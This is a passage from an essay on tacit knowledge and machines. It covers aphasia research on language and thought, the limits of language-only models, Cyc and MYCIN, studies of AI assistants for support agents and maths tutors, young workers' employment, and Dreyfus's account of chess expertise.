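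Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, brought together two decades of such evidence. They report that the language areas are also largely inactive while people do mathematics, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. They know of no kind of thinking that has proved impossible for every patient with severe aphasia. Conversely, some people with brain damage speak normally but have trouble reasoning, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have intellectual disabilities while their language is close to typical.

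Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages seem shaped by communication. Common words tend to be short, for example, which saves speakers effort. The linguist Noam Chomsky has used ambiguity to argue the opposite, since a tool for communicating shouldn't leave listeners unsure what the speaker means. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. Someone thinking about going to the bank knows whether they mean the river, so ambiguity is harder to explain if language is mainly for thinking.

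The language areas are still involved in some tasks that contain no words. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes one, judging pictured events. Healthy people may often use language for tasks they could do without it.

### Patients who do worse

The main objection is that many people with aphasia do have trouble reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. When asked to put drawings in order, the patients with aphasia scored 35 percent on average and the others 61 percent. In a larger group, patients had to sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Those with aphasia completed 2.6 of 6 rounds, compared with 4.4 for the rest, and patients who had more trouble understanding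 speech tended to do worse at sorting.

However, the patients with aphasia also had brain injuries about four times as large. Baldo and colleagues corrected for the size of the injury, but not for its location. Kean and colleagues point out that the language areas lie close to areas used for other kinds of thinking, and a stroke can easily damage both. The same objection applies to *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, in which 14 people who were gradually losing their language did worse than healthy people on silent videos about false beliefs.

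It is also unclear whether reasoning in particular suffered. Baldo and colleagues also gave their patients an easier test of spotting what was missing from a drawing, and found no significant difference between the groups after their corrections. But by the test's norms, seven of the 37 patients with aphasia were impaired at spotting the missing part, and only five were impaired at ordering the drawings.

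The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. If S.A. can reason without grammar, grammar isn't necessary for that reasoning, however badly other patients do. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language helps with reasoning. They quote the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who remembered a "dramatic silence" in her head after a stroke. She could still think in pictures but found it harder to reason. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help people keep track of intermediate results, though they think digits and diagrams may do this as well.

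People may still need language to learn to reason. Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She later learned many words but very little grammar. On one test, she solved every puzzle that required only spotting patterns, but just 20 percent of those that required working out how shapes were related. She had also never been to school, so it is hard to say how much of her difficulty was due to language. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that deaf children who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although they develop some of these abilities late.

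The experimenters were also limited to tasks they could explain with gestures, drawings and flash cards. Nobody has tested whether S.A. could work out if a promise made by mistake is still binding, and it is hard to see how anyone could ask him. The thoughts most likely to depend on language are the hardest to test in people who have lost it. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts. That might be true of some of these untested thoughts.

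### How often people think in words

People without aphasia often assume they think mostly in words. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt checks this by giving people a beeper that goes off at random during the day. When it beeps, they note what was in their mind just before, and Hurlburt or a colleague later interviews them about it.

According to *Inner Speech*, a review of research on the subject, people in Hurlburt's studies were talking to themselves in about 20 to 25 percent of the samples on average. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* reports that the figure for individual young adults ranged from 0 to 75 percent.

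People can be badly wrong about how often they think in words. In *What goes on in the resting-state?*, a woman called Jane expected to find words in 90 or 95 percent of her samples but found them in only 14 percent. In another 25 percent, she was thinking something definite without any words, pictures or other symbols. At one beep, she was wondering whether anyone can do two things at once "100%", and the "100%" was clear to her although no words had gone through her mind.

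These figures depend heavily on the method. In an earlier beeper study, college students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep, and about three quarters of the samples included an inner monologue. Hurlburt thinks questionnaires exaggerate how common inner monologue is, but Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024) dispute the comparison he based this on in *Comparing incomparables*. The figures also don't show that three quarters of thought is wordless, because a person may be tasting soup when the beeper goes off and not thinking about anything.

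If thinking required inner speech, people who have very little of it should struggle. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group remembered fewer words from short lists. On lists of unrelated words, they put an average of 3.7 out of 5 in the right place, compared with 4.2 for the second group. The first group also found it harder to judge from two pictures whether the objects' names rhymed. But inner speech made no difference when people switched back and forth between adding and subtracting, although other research had suggested that people do this by reminding themselves in words. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that people without much of an inner voice may have learned other ways to keep track.

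So the iceberg claim is right that a good deal of human thought is non-verbal, but much of this non-verbal thought is conscious. Jane could report her wordless thoughts, and S.A. was presumably aware of the sum he was doing.

### Does learning from language limit a machine to language?

In 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. In 2025 the writer Benjamin Riley made a similar case using the brain research, including the work of Fedorenko and colleagues. The argument goes roughly like this:

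1. Language and thought are separate in people.
2. A language model learns only from language.
3. Therefore a language model can acquire language but not thought.

The evidence for the first step is good, at least for the kinds of thinking that researchers have tested. The problem is the conclusion, because what a system learns from doesn't determine what it learns to do. Suppose a model's training text includes many sums like 36 ÷ (3 × 2) = 6. The model could memorise some of them, but there are far too many possible sums to memorise them all. To predict the answers to new ones, it has to do something equivalent to working out the brackets first, whether or not that counts as language.

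Text also records the results of thinking that wasn't verbal. S.O. could barely produce a word, but he could write 2.9, 2.99, 2.995. A model trained on those numbers would learn from reasoning that involved no sentences. Similarly, someone who writes directions to a station may have pictured the whole route before finding words for it, and the directions work only if they match the actual streets.

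The name "language model" describes what the network learns from, but it may wrongly suggest that the network does only what the language areas of a brain do. In an interview for *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (Dolan, 2026), Hope Kean, who led the 2026 study, says that the human separation of language and reasoning need not be "the only architecture capable of supporting complex thought", and that machines may reach similar abilities by quite different means.

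The critics are right that fluent writing is poor evidence of thought. Some patients speak well and reason badly, and a machine could do the same, so we have to judge language models on problems where sounding plausible isn't enough. Kean and colleagues note that networks trained only on language could struggle with formal logic, and did much better when they translated a problem into logical symbols for another program to solve. This was a fair criticism of earlier models, but language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

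These models usually write out their reasoning in words before they answer. S.A. and the other two men were also allowed pencil and paper for the intermediate steps of their sums, but they wrote those steps in digits.

### What text leaves out

Browning and LeCun have a better argument, which doesn't depend on aphasia. People learn much of what they know about the physical world by seeing and handling it, and they write very little of this down. Writers rarely explain how far a full mug can tilt before it spills, because readers already know. LeCun's estimate of how much a four-year-old has seen is meant to show how much of this knowledge is missing from text.

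Some of this knowledge leaves traces in text, as adjective order does. People complain about sofas that wouldn't go round the bend in the stairs, and they write stories in which dropped glasses break and dropped cushions don't. But text contains little information about exact shapes, distances and forces, so a model could easily learn that sofas get stuck on stairs without being able to tell whether a particular sofa will.

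The patients can't help the critics show what a mind would lack if it had only sentences. S.A. had lost his grammar, but he could still see and handle things, and he had a lifetime of experience with them. His case shows that people can reason without sentences. The critics would need someone who had nothing but sentences, and every human being who has learned language has also had a body and at least some senses.

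The argument is about text, not machines. Many leading models now learn from images as well as text, and developers can also train networks on video. LeCun has spent years on systems that learn from video, which would make little sense if he thought physical knowledge were impossible to encode. He disagrees with the makers of language models about what a machine should learn from, whereas Denning thinks no training material would be enough.

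Researchers could test how much text leaves out by training two similar models, one on text alone and the other on text and video. They would describe to both a stack of crockery unlike any in their training and ask which plate someone could pull out without bringing down the rest. If the model trained on video did much better, Browning and LeCun would be right about the limits of text, but that would not strengthen the barrier argument. Video also leaves things out, such as how a plate feels to the person holding it as it starts to slip.

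## Getting experts' knowledge into machines: Cyc, call centres and maths tutors

A waiter can often tell that a stack of plates is about to slip. An engineer who wants a machine to do the same can ask the waiter to explain, or can record waiters at work and train a network on the recordings. For decades AI researchers mostly asked experts to explain, because they had few recordings and no good way to learn from them. If tacit knowledge cannot be encoded, neither method should work.

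### Rules from interviews

An expert system is a program that makes decisions using if-then rules that its builders have obtained from specialists. The best-known example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. One of its rules went roughly like this:

- IF the organism is Gram-positive (it holds a certain dye), and it is round, and it grows in chains,
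- THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's rating of how strongly the findings support the conclusion, where 1 would be certainty. If another rule supported the same conclusion at 0.4, MYCIN used it to close 40 percent of the remaining distance to 1:

0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

To get the roughly 500 rules MYCIN needed, its builders interviewed doctors, wrote down what they said as rules, ran the program on real cases and went back to ask what it had missed. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who led much of Stanford's work on expert systems, called this stage, knowledge acquisition, the bottleneck. He had found that a program's performance depended much more on how much knowledge it contained than on how cleverly it reasoned. The reasoning part could be reused for another subject, but every new rule took a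 specialist's and a programmer's time, and specialists often couldn't say how they had reached a decision.

The method still worked well. In a 1979 evaluation by Victor Yu and colleagues, outside specialists judged recommended treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing the source of each one. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, and none of the five Stanford faculty members scored above 62.5 percent. So doctors could put a good deal of their expertise into rules, at least for one narrow problem.

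An expert system contained no knowledge outside that problem. Douglas Lenat, another Stanford computer scientist, liked to say that a medical program might diagnose a rusty old car with measles.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

In 1984, Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense for machines. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what went into it in *CYC*. Nobody eats while asleep. You can usually see other people's noses, but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because telling them to another person would be confusing or insulting.

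A program needs common sense to understand ordinary sentences. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat believed that a program couldn't learn common sense by reading until it had enough of it to understand what it read. People would therefore have to write the first million facts and rules by hand, and from the mid-1990s the program could start to learn the rest for itself. He later wrote that he had begun "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative".

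Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how facts were added to Cyc. Staff searched texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense, such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. Staff then made the fact as general as possible ("animals have heads") and added the related facts that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal. Finally, they translated these facts into a logical language.

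A well-chosen general rule could save a lot of work. Cyc would have needed about 100 million separate rules to state that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule, which was to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

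Nearly every rule also has exceptions. For example, you can't normally see someone's heart, but you can during heart surgery. At first, Cyc's staff gave each rule a certainty factor, as MYCIN's builders had, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They switched to treating each rule as true by default within a stated context, such as ordinary daylight among healthy adults.

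By 1995, Cyc had about a million hand-written rules and facts, which had taken about 100 person-years. By 2023, it had tens of millions, and the effort had reached 2,000 person-years. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, says the first decade of research cost $100 million. It found that larger teams usually got less done in total, so hiring more people wasn't an easy solution.

Lenat had hoped the program would take over the work, but it never did. Software helped the staff to generalise a rule or notice a contradiction, but in 2023 people were still writing the rules and checking each one. Cyc found some commercial uses, such as identifying patients for clinical studies, and MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that after 31 years it was "finally ready to go to work". But *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) called it impressive but brittle, partly because questions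 in ordinary English never quite match its precise concepts. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) concluded that this line of research had produced no robust system with common sense.

It is hard to be more exact about how well Cyc works. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. In a 2023 paper, Marcus and Lenat praise Cyc for keeping a complete record of the steps behind each answer, which language models lacked. They also report contradictory answers from ChatGPT, first that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

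Lenat died later that year, but the project continues, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025). The paper also says language models do very well on tasks that need world knowledge, although they hold most of it implicitly. In 1995 Lenat was sure that statistics about which words occur together could not settle what "they" means in the sentence about the police. Language models now handle such sentences easily. Writers hardly ever state that barns have no heads, but they use pronouns as if everyone knew it, and a model trained to predict their next words can learn from that.

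Cyc tested whether people could write common sense down, and its staff deliberately avoided machine learning in the early years. Denning nonetheless counts the project's long struggle as evidence that machine learning can't capture common sense.

### Too many rules, or the wrong form

One explanation of the trouble is that common sense contains too many rules. This fits much of what Cyc's staff wrote, since "barns don't have heads" is a good rule but there are millions more like it. Lenat first thought that a million rules would be enough to get the program learning, but even tens of millions were not enough.

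The other explanation is that expert knowledge doesn't take the form of rules. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher who always guides his knife through the gaps between an ox's joints. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that because these factors vary continuously and all affect one another, no list of if-then rules, however long, could capture the skill.

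Suppose ten quantities matter to the cut and the rule book distinguishes ten levels of each. It would need a rule for each of the ten billion (10¹⁰) combinations. Someone who wrote one rule a minute without stopping would finish in about 19,000 years. Ten levels describe the angle of a wrist only crudely, so a good rule book would have to be far longer.

This makes Cheng's explanation seem less like an alternative to the one about numbers. A rule book could approximate Cook Ding's skill as closely as anyone liked, but the skill fits rules so badly that the book would need an unmanageable number of them. Cheng says the obstacle is one of principle, yet also allows that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case. Connections between continuous quantities don't always make something impossible to write down, either. Every planet constantly pulls on every other planet, and Newton's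 law of gravitation describes this in one line. If Cook Ding's skill can't be written down, it must be because no short formula for it exists or because nobody has found one.

Cheng also offers a proof that no set of human-readable rules can fully describe what a language model does. Cheng argues that such rules would amount to an expert system, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. But the historical evidence covers only the expert systems people actually built, so it doesn't rule out that one with a trillion rules could match a language model.

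Some kinds of knowledge are hard to get into machines mainly because they are hard to put into words. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. But most of Cyc consisted of everyday facts, which were difficult to capture mainly because there were so many of them.

Neither explains another of Cyc's problems, which was finding the facts relevant to a question among millions that weren't. Cyc originally had a general reasoning program that could in principle combine any of its rules. Lenat and Marcus report that this program, used as a last resort, had run out of time on more than a million questions in a row. The staff quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper appeared. By then Cyc relied on more than 1,000 specialised programs, for tasks such as balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the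 staff showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they skipped most of the steps. Cyc therefore still depended on experts being able to explain how they reasoned.

All these problems come from trying to put knowledge into words. Cheng holds that language models succeed because they store in their weights what nobody could state as rules, and does not support the idea that machines can't have such knowledge.

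### Support agents with a machine at their elbow

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating tasks that people understand only tacitly. He used it to explain which jobs computers had replaced. A programmer could write out the procedure for bookkeeping but not for managing a team or cleaning a hotel room. Office jobs in the middle of the pay scale had therefore declined, while jobs at the top and bottom had grown.

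Autor did not expect this to go on indefinitely. He predicted that many middle-paid jobs would survive because they mix routine tasks with others that need judgement, flexibility or skill with people. A medical technician, for example, has to follow procedures and deal with frightened patients. Autor knew that machine learning might get around the paradox by learning from examples instead of following instructions, but he found its results in 2014 uneven and thought the obstacles to automating common sense were still immense.

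Customer support may offer a way around the paradox. Experienced agents learn which question to ask first and how to calm a customer down, and because they work by typing, the company has a record of how they do it.

In *Generative AI at Work*, first released in 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that sells business software. The company had given its support agents an assistant, built on a language model, that followed each chat and suggested replies. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, gives the number of agents as 5,179. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet.

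With the assistant, agents resolved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, but the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. Its developers had trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. This would explain why the best agents gained so little, since it was suggesting methods they already used. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones once they had the assistant.

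The similarity in writing is weak evidence of learning, because agents who accept suggestions from the same program will sound alike even if they have learned nothing. Better evidence is that when the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it were still faster than they had been before they got it, so they had probably learned from it. Even so, some of what they learned may have been product information already in the company's manuals.

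The company didn't choose at random who got the assistant first. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, did choose at random which customer service agents got an assistant. Its agents deal with refunds, returns and late deliveries, often in several chats at once. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents who used it finished chats sooner and got better ratings, and the weaker agents gained most. But customers were about as likely as before to come back within three days with the same problem.

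The best fifth of Alibaba's agents got worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' work, because they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly when they used it. If so, part of the agents' skill was in pacing several conversations at once, and the assistant didn't help them do that because it advised on one chat at a time.

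The Alibaba result also makes it less clear what an assistant passes on. Its weaker agents became quicker and more pleasant to deal with, but the study detected no improvement in how often agents solved the problem for good. In the earlier study, by contrast, agents resolved more problems an hour, while customer satisfaction changed little on average. The software company's problems were longer and more complicated, so its agents may have had more technical knowledge to gain.

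### Eight steps from 320 tutoring conversations

Whatever the call-centre assistant learned from the best agents stayed in its weights. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to put experts' knowledge into words.

They used records of online maths lessons for children aged roughly six to eleven. Each record ends with a child's mistake and an inexperienced tutor's reply. Another research team had already asked expert teachers how they would have replied instead. In one lesson, the problem is that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the child answers that he has 10 left. The inexperienced tutor calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike eats.

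That team had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say, and turned the answers into a three-step method. The tutor works out what kind of error the child has made, picks a strategy (such as giving a hint or simplifying the question) from a list, and picks an intention (such as motivating the child) from another list.

Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both the inexperienced and the expert replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It came up with eight steps:

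1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the child's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give an example that corrects the mistake.
6. Encourage the child to try again.
7. Check that the child has understood.
8. End with some encouragement.

They also had GPT-4o write one set of steps without seeing any conversations, and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps, like the experts' method.

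Next they recruited 500 people online who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them to one of the four kinds of guidance or to none. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies and then wrote replies to five new mistakes. The researchers dropped people who hadn't followed the instructions or paid attention, which left 456. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted the average from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

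| Guidance | People | Gap to the experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from conversations | 94 | 0.463 |
| The experts' own method | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps, from conversations | 91 | −0.088 |

With the eight steps, novices scored very slightly above the experts, though the margin of error runs from 0.78 points above to 0.61 below. The eight steps beat the experts' own method by 0.517 points, a statistically significant difference. Cho and colleagues conclude that the experts knew more than they could tell, as Polanyi said, and that GPT-4o could be used to put some of that knowledge into words.

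The advantage of the eight steps was mainly in tone. People with the eight steps came 0.818 points closer to the experts on caring than people with the experts' method, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on usefulness. About 60 percent of the replies from people with the eight steps opened with something like "Good try", because step 2 was to begin that way. The experts' method includes encouragement only as one option in each of two long lists.

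Expert teachers could probably put "acknowledge the child's effort" into words, and most would surely agree with it at once if asked. In Collins's terms, this looks like relational knowledge, which the experts could have stated but didn't, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention in an interview. GPT-4o helped in the same way as the software developer who watched the baker, by drawing on what the experts did as well as what they said.

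The experts' decision to have the child draw the cookies is closer to what Polanyi meant. They had to see that this child needed a picture and that erasing part of it would show what subtraction means. The eight steps include offering an example, but no method for thinking of a good one.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the experts. Their method asks a beginner to choose from two lists of ten or so options, whereas the eight steps are a checklist of plain instructions. Some of the difference in results may come from how each was written. But the writing can't explain all of it, because the steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the experts' method.

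GPT-4o wrote the eight steps and also did most of the scoring, so it may have favoured replies that followed its own advice. The pattern was similar when Cho and colleagues had Grok 4 Fast, a different company's model, do the scoring. They also asked eight experienced tutors to rate a sample of replies. The tutors' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning maths. No child saw the replies, so nobody knows whether they would have helped.

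In another part of the study, GPT-4o used the guidance to write replies itself. The steps from the conversations again beat the experts' method, but two web pages of general teaching tips did about as well overall. Replies based on the general tips were about as caring or more caring, but less useful, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. So GPT-4o learned something about teaching maths from the conversations. But its steps weren't significantly more useful than the experts' method, so the experts seem to have been able to state much of it themselves.

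With only one to three conversations, GPT-4o's steps led to erratic replies that scored near or below the experts' level, but with many more, the replies consistently scored above it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, produced steps that led to worse replies than the experts' own method, even when it had the conversations.

### Work that leaves a record

A model can learn from experts' behaviour only if there is a record of it. Support agents and online tutors type what they say, and their employers keep the text. A tutor who teaches a child in person may be just as skilled, but nobody writes down what the tutor says, when they wait, or how they notice that the child has stopped listening. Other experts share their most useful knowledge only in conversation with colleagues, which leaves no record either.

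A company without records could have a language model interview its staff. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested a program that asks one employee after another what the columns in a database mean, and follows up when someone suggests a colleague. It recovered the full description in 94.9 percent of 864 trials. The employees were also language models, and they had been given the facts in words. The trials show that a program can track down scattered knowledge that people can state, but they don't show how it would handle a person who has a skill but can't describe it.

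A record can also omit relevant parts of an expert's work. The tutoring conversations contained each expert's reply but not the replies the expert considered and rejected. The Alibaba assistant learned from chats and order details, and a transcript of one chat doesn't show how an agent divided their attention among several chats.

### Book knowledge and experience in the job market

If experience is still harder for machines to acquire than book knowledge, AI might reduce the hiring of young workers first, because new graduates have plenty of book knowledge but little experience. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests this as one possible explanation for what has happened to young workers in the United States.

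The payroll records covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

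Other details fit the idea that AI is replacing book knowledge. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The losses among young people were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence about codified and tacit knowledge only suggestive, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

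Several other causes are possible. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when an earlier version of the study came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for differences between them.

| Adjustment | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
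|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. This is hard to interpret, because graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the economists are looking for.

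Trends in the exposed occupations also differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

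The call-centre study makes the explanation from book knowledge harder to accept. Customer service is one of the occupations exposed to AI in which young people's employment fell but older workers' did not. Yet in the software company's call centre, the AI assistant seems to have given beginners some of what experienced agents know. If AI can supply experience, experienced agents should be the ones who have become easier to replace.

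Reduced hiring may be a simpler explanation for both findings. The gap for young workers opened because companies hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. If each agent can handle more customers, an employer can save money by not replacing those who leave, and most of the people who then miss out on a job will be young. This would happen whether the assistant supplied book knowledge or experience. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that employers have cut the hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than a general slowdown would explain.

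Even if AI is replacing book knowledge first, that wouldn't show that it will stop there. Autor's forecast has held up reasonably well for experienced workers so far, but he assumed that tacit knowledge would remain hard to automate. That assumption already looks doubtful in call centres, where companies have years of recorded chats.

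## Expert intuition: chess masters and chess programs

Chess players write down every move of a serious game, so their expertise leaves an even fuller record than a call-centre agent's. But nobody can tell from the moves how a player found them, and strong players often say only that they saw what to do. From the 1960s on, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used chess as one of his main examples in arguing that experts see what matters without applying rules, so machines that follow rules will fall short of them.

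### Zeroing in and counting out

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965) reviewed progress toward this goal in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. A program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and Dreyfus found no program that could play even decent amateur chess.

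Chess programs had too many possible moves to consider. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30⁴, or 810,000, ways to play the next four moves (two by each side), and about 656 billion ways to play the next eight. Programmers used rules of thumb to ignore unpromising moves, but every rule they tried either left too many moves or threw out some good ones. Giving up the queen, for example, is usually a blunder but occasionally wins the game. Simon's colleague Allen Newell had suggested that a program should look for queen sacrifices once in a while, at random, but Dreyfus replied that it should look for them when they were relevant.

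Simon and his colleagues estimated that a human chess player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving. In a transcript they published, a player thinking aloud first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through moves that might win it. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out".

He denied that zeroing in was just fast, unconscious counting out. If unconscious counting were good enough to find the rook, the player could let it run until it found the best move. If it weren't, it's hard to see how a slow, conscious version would help. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a quick, shallow search could pick out a few moves for a slower, deeper search to check.

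Dreyfus's own explanation, taken from Polanyi, was that things at the edge of our attention affect how we see whatever we are focusing on. Someone who knows a house sees its front as thicker than a facade because they are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. Similarly, pieces all over the board can make one corner look promising or dangerous to a player who isn't thinking about those pieces.

Dreyfus concluded that programs would make no further progress on such tasks until there were "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only existing model for them. Denning's claim is stronger, since Dreyfus allowed that a machine that works more like a brain might succeed.

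### From rules to intuition

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who taught operations research at Berkeley, later worked out how people become experts. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report for the US Air Force, describes five stages of learning a skill from an instructor. Chess illustrates the first four.

| Stage | What the learner does | In chess |
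|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features that anyone can recognise | Adds up the standard values of the pieces |
| Competence | Recognises patterns from experience and follows guidelines about them | Spots a weakness on the king's side and knows how to reduce it |
| Proficiency | Sees the whole situation in terms of a goal, but still chooses by a remembered principle | Treats an unbalanced pawn structure as crucial or irrelevant, depending on the plan |
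| Expertise | Responds to the situation without needing a principle | Sees the position and thinks of a good move |

The fifth stage, mastery, involves no new mental ability. Experts reach it in moments when they are so absorbed that they stop monitoring themselves and perform even better than usual.

On this account, only beginners rely on rules, so a programmer who asks an expert for rules may get ones the expert stopped using years ago.

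The brothers relied mostly on what pilots, musicians and chess players reported about their own learning, but they also cited some experiments. In one, 24 people had to check whether a set of items broke an "if-then" rule. Only seven got it right when the rule was about arbitrary symbols, but 22 did when it was about stamps on sealed envelopes. The result suggests that people reason better about familiar things, though it doesn't show that they reason without rules.

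Another study found that judges setting bail followed published guidelines in a laboratory, but in court they relied heavily on what lawyers and probation officers recommended. This is odd evidence for intuition, since "do what the probation officer recommends" is a rule, and an easy one to program. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also admitted that they could not rule out in principle that the brain stores experience as rules, though they saw no evidence that it does.

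### Five seconds at the board

The brothers also drew on the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but considered better moves. De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse.

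In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing a board of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master correctly placed about 16 on average, the club player eight and the beginner four. The master complained that some positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange. With nine better-chosen positions, the three players placed 81, 49 and 33 percent of the pieces correctly.

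Chase and Simon also put the pieces on random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master had therefore remembered real positions by recognising familiar arrangements, and didn't have an unusually good memory in general.

To find these arrangements, Chase and Simon timed how players put the pieces back. When the players copied a board they could still see, they rarely paused more than two seconds between pieces unless they looked at it again. The researchers therefore treated a longer pause in the memory test as the end of one group of pieces, or "chunk". If a master can remember 20 pieces but has room for only about five items in short-term memory, each item must be a chunk of about four pieces. By later estimates, a master knows around 50,000 chunks.

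Chase and Simon argued that years of practice turn slow, conscious reasoning into "fast, unconscious perceptual processing". Simon later said that intuition is simply recognition. A familiar pattern brings a move to mind, just as a familiar face brings a name.

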